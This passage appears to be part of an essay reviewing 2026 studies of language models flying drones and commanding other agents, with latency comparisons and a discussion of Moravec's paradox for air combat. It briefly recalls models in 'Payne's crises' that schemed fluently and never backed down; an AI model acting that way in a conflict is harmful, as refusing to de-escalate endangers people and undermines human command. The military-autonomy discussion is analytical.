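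*Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (Dantas, 2026) describes a tool that finds relevant passages in air combat manuals and has a language model write an answer from them. Three Brazilian Air Force fighter pilots rated the answers to five tactical questions. The three models tested, all small enough to run without an internet connection, averaged between 4.0 and 4.4 out of 5. That is encouraging for a study aid, but the pilots judged only whether the answers agreed with a manual, which is very different from judging a fight.

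### Language models at the controls

Nuclear crises are a matter of strategy. Researchers studying tactics have mostly had general-purpose models fly small drones, which is safer and easier to score than starting with jets.

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on flying a drone. Each model received a picture from the drone's camera and an instruction such as "go to the white car". At each step it could pick a point to fly towards, turn, stop to think, or declare that it had arrived, and a simple controller moved the drone. Gemini 3.7 Flash did best in simulation, completing 64.4% of its flights. Some small models reached the target but flew past it without declaring that they had arrived.

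Navaratnarajah, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Mission-Level Evaluation for Aerial MLLM Agents*, set longer tasks, such as reading a number plate, following a road or dropping a package beside a tent. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 22 models, succeeded in 34.8% of missions, compared with 84.4% for people. Skill at other work did not carry over evenly, as Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in only 3.3% of missions and Gemma 4, a freely downloadable model, in 26.7%. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones in the same family, and stronger models have come out since, so the gap with people has probably narrowed. The human figure comes from five people, three of whom flew with an ordinary keyboard instead of choosing one move at a time as the models did.

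Speed is a separate problem from accuracy, and a bigger one for a fighter aircraft. In Park and colleagues' outdoor tests, the slower models lost targets moving at only 0.3 metres a second, around a fifth of walking pace. *LLMs for High-Frequency Decision-Making* (2026) measured a small general model, Qwen2.5, before and after training on simulated flight. The table shows how far a fighter's nose would swing between decisions in a turn of 25 degrees a second.

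| Model | Seconds per decision | Swing of the nose |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, flying a drone | 3.5 | 88° |
| GPT-5, flying a drone | 1.4 | 35° |
| Qwen2.5 before training | 1.7 to 2.5 | 41° to 62° |
| Qwen2.5 after training | 0.10 to 0.14 | 2.4° to 3.6° |
| Programs in the AlphaDogfight Trials | 0.02 | 0.5° |

Training made Qwen2.5 about 17 times faster. That would be fast enough for a job like choosing a fighting style ten times a second, as Lockheed Martin's selector did, but too slow to keep a gun aimed at an opponent. The speedup came from training a general model for one task, which is how people make narrow systems.

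Training on the task also helps language models keep small drones apart in crowded airspace. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (2026), a model without this training often came dangerously close to other drones and very rarely finished without an incident. Training reduced the near misses, both with drones flown by other language models and with drones that followed fixed rules.

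Faster computers alone would not let general models fly combat aircraft. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested models on controlling legged robots, which need about 83 commands a second. The models managed between 0.2 and 0.4. The researchers removed the time pressure by pausing the simulator while each model thought, but the models still mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly. None ever got a humanoid robot to stand up from the floor. Balancing a falling body is a different task from flying an aeroplane, but both need a steady stream of small, exact corrections.

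The models also keep time poorly. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* reports 110 simulated flights in which a model had to take off, hover for about ten seconds and land. Only 26 hovers came within two seconds of the requested time, and hover times across all the flights ranged from 1.1 to 26.7 seconds. The models had no clock or timer, so they could only let time pass by requesting another reading from the drone. A simple timer would be more accurate, and a narrow autopilot has one built in.

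### Language models giving the orders

General models do much better when another model does the flying. Park and colleagues tested the same models in two arrangements. In one, a single model steered four drones. In the other, it commanded four copies of a faster model through written orders, and each copy flew one drone. Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded in 50% of tasks when it steered and 93% when it commanded. Every untrained model did better as commander.

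In the hardest of these tasks, three signs in different places each showed a number, and the drones had to read all three, add them up and enter the corridor marked with the total. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 each succeeded in 80% of attempts as commander, and no other model passed 40%. Models that scored well on general tests of seeing and understanding were nearly always the better commanders, with a correlation of 0.91, so broad ability did help with this kind of task.

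Training a small model to fly drones made it a worse commander. Park and colleagues took one of the smallest models, which had failed every flight, and trained it on made-up examples of drone control. It then completed 31% of simulated flights. On a real drone it reached 55%, ahead of Gemini 3.7 Flash at 45% and Claude Opus 5 at 30%, because the others were too slow to follow a moving target. But its success rate as a commander fell from 33% to 3%. Park and colleagues write that the data "taught it to fly, not to command". Each model made only five real flights per task, so the exact percentages from those flights mean little. Still, the fast, narrowly trained model flew better than the slower general models, which were better at command.

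Engineers are building this division of labour into many designs. The survey *Vision-Language Navigation for Aerial Robots* (2026) describes systems in which a language model plans and a conventional controller follows the plan while steering around obstacles. In one of them, SkyVLN, the controller repeatedly computes the best path for the next few moments, much as the Stanford helicopter program did. The planner can take several seconds because the controller keeps the aircraft safe in the meantime.

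*Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026) applies the idea to defending an area against drones, where the contacts include birds, harmless civilian drones and intruders disguised as birds. Language models set a priority for each contact, and an auction then assigns the defending drones. Suppose chasing a contact has a value of 10 and a cost of 3, so a drone bids 7. If a model with little authority classifies the contact as a bird, it can only halve the value, and the resulting bid of 2 may still win if there is no better option. If the model can set the value to zero, the bid is −3 and no drone goes. The model therefore needs enough authority for its correct judgements to do much good, but that authority also makes its mistakes more harmful.

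Supervising a long mission is harder than giving one order. In the tests with the drone that had to hover, researchers also asked models to supervise a survey flight of more than ten minutes, and six of nine attempts failed. The models had tried to keep the plan in their running conversation and lost track of where they were in it. A longer survey, of nearly 38 minutes, succeeded when ordinary software kept track of the plan, even though the program in charge was disconnected for four minutes. The same tests included 110 orders to fly far outside a permitted area. Models refused 48 of them and a simple software fence blocked the other 62, so no drone left the area. General models did the planning in these systems, but narrow software was better at remembering the plan and enforcing its limits.

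A general model can also write the narrow software itself. *Project Pilot*, from Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes a test in which models wrote programs for a small drone to find and follow a person in an office. The test had five parts, including mapping the rooms and detecting the person, and researchers had used AI coding tools to help set a standard for each. At its best, Claude Fable 5 beat the standard on four parts, but on average it did so on only three. In a flight with a real drone, it followed the person more closely than the researchers' own program did. However, it failed at mapping and flew the drone toward a wall that it had mistaken for a doorway.

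### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that it is comparatively easy to make a computer match an adult at intelligence tests or draughts, and very hard to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move about. He argued that our ancestors evolved the ability to see, balance and grab things over hundreds of millions of years, so these skills feel effortless to us although they are very complicated. Abstract reasoning is recent, so it feels difficult, but it may be less complicated.

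General-purpose models can reason about a rival's credibility and add up numbers from three signs, but they fly into walls or fail to stand up. Judging by these tests, general reasoning will probably be useful for planning before it is useful in the cockpit.

Narrow systems fit this pattern less neatly. Programs could fly a helicopter upside down in 2004 and beat champion drone racers in 2022, so machines have been capable of precise control for a long time. Moravec's explanation may account for this too, because none of our ancestors flew and people have no ancient talent for it that a machine has to match. The sky is also far emptier than a kitchen. The parts of tactical flying where machines still do badly, such as spotting a man under a tree or telling a doorway from a wall, depend on vision, which is an ancient skill.

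The ability to plan does not make a model's plans wise, either. The models that schemed fluently in Payne's crises never backed down, and a commander who can't back down is dangerous at any level of war. Moravec's paradox does not cover this failing, since it concerns what a machine can do and not what goals it should have.

A slow planner can still be useful in air combat for decisions that can wait a few seconds. A long-range missile can take most of a minute to arrive. A model that needs 3.5 seconds would be too slow to dodge the missile, but it could help choose which group to attack, or signal to an uncrewed jet that its escort orders no longer fit, as an F-22 pilot now has to.

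But the planner has to be on the aircraft if an enemy can jam the link, and the best planners are large models. The smallest models Park and colleagues tested would fit on a small drone's computer, but in the hardest task they succeeded as commanders at most once in ten attempts. A fighter-sized jet has the space and power for a much bigger computer, so model size should be less of a problem for an uncrewed jet than for a small drone.
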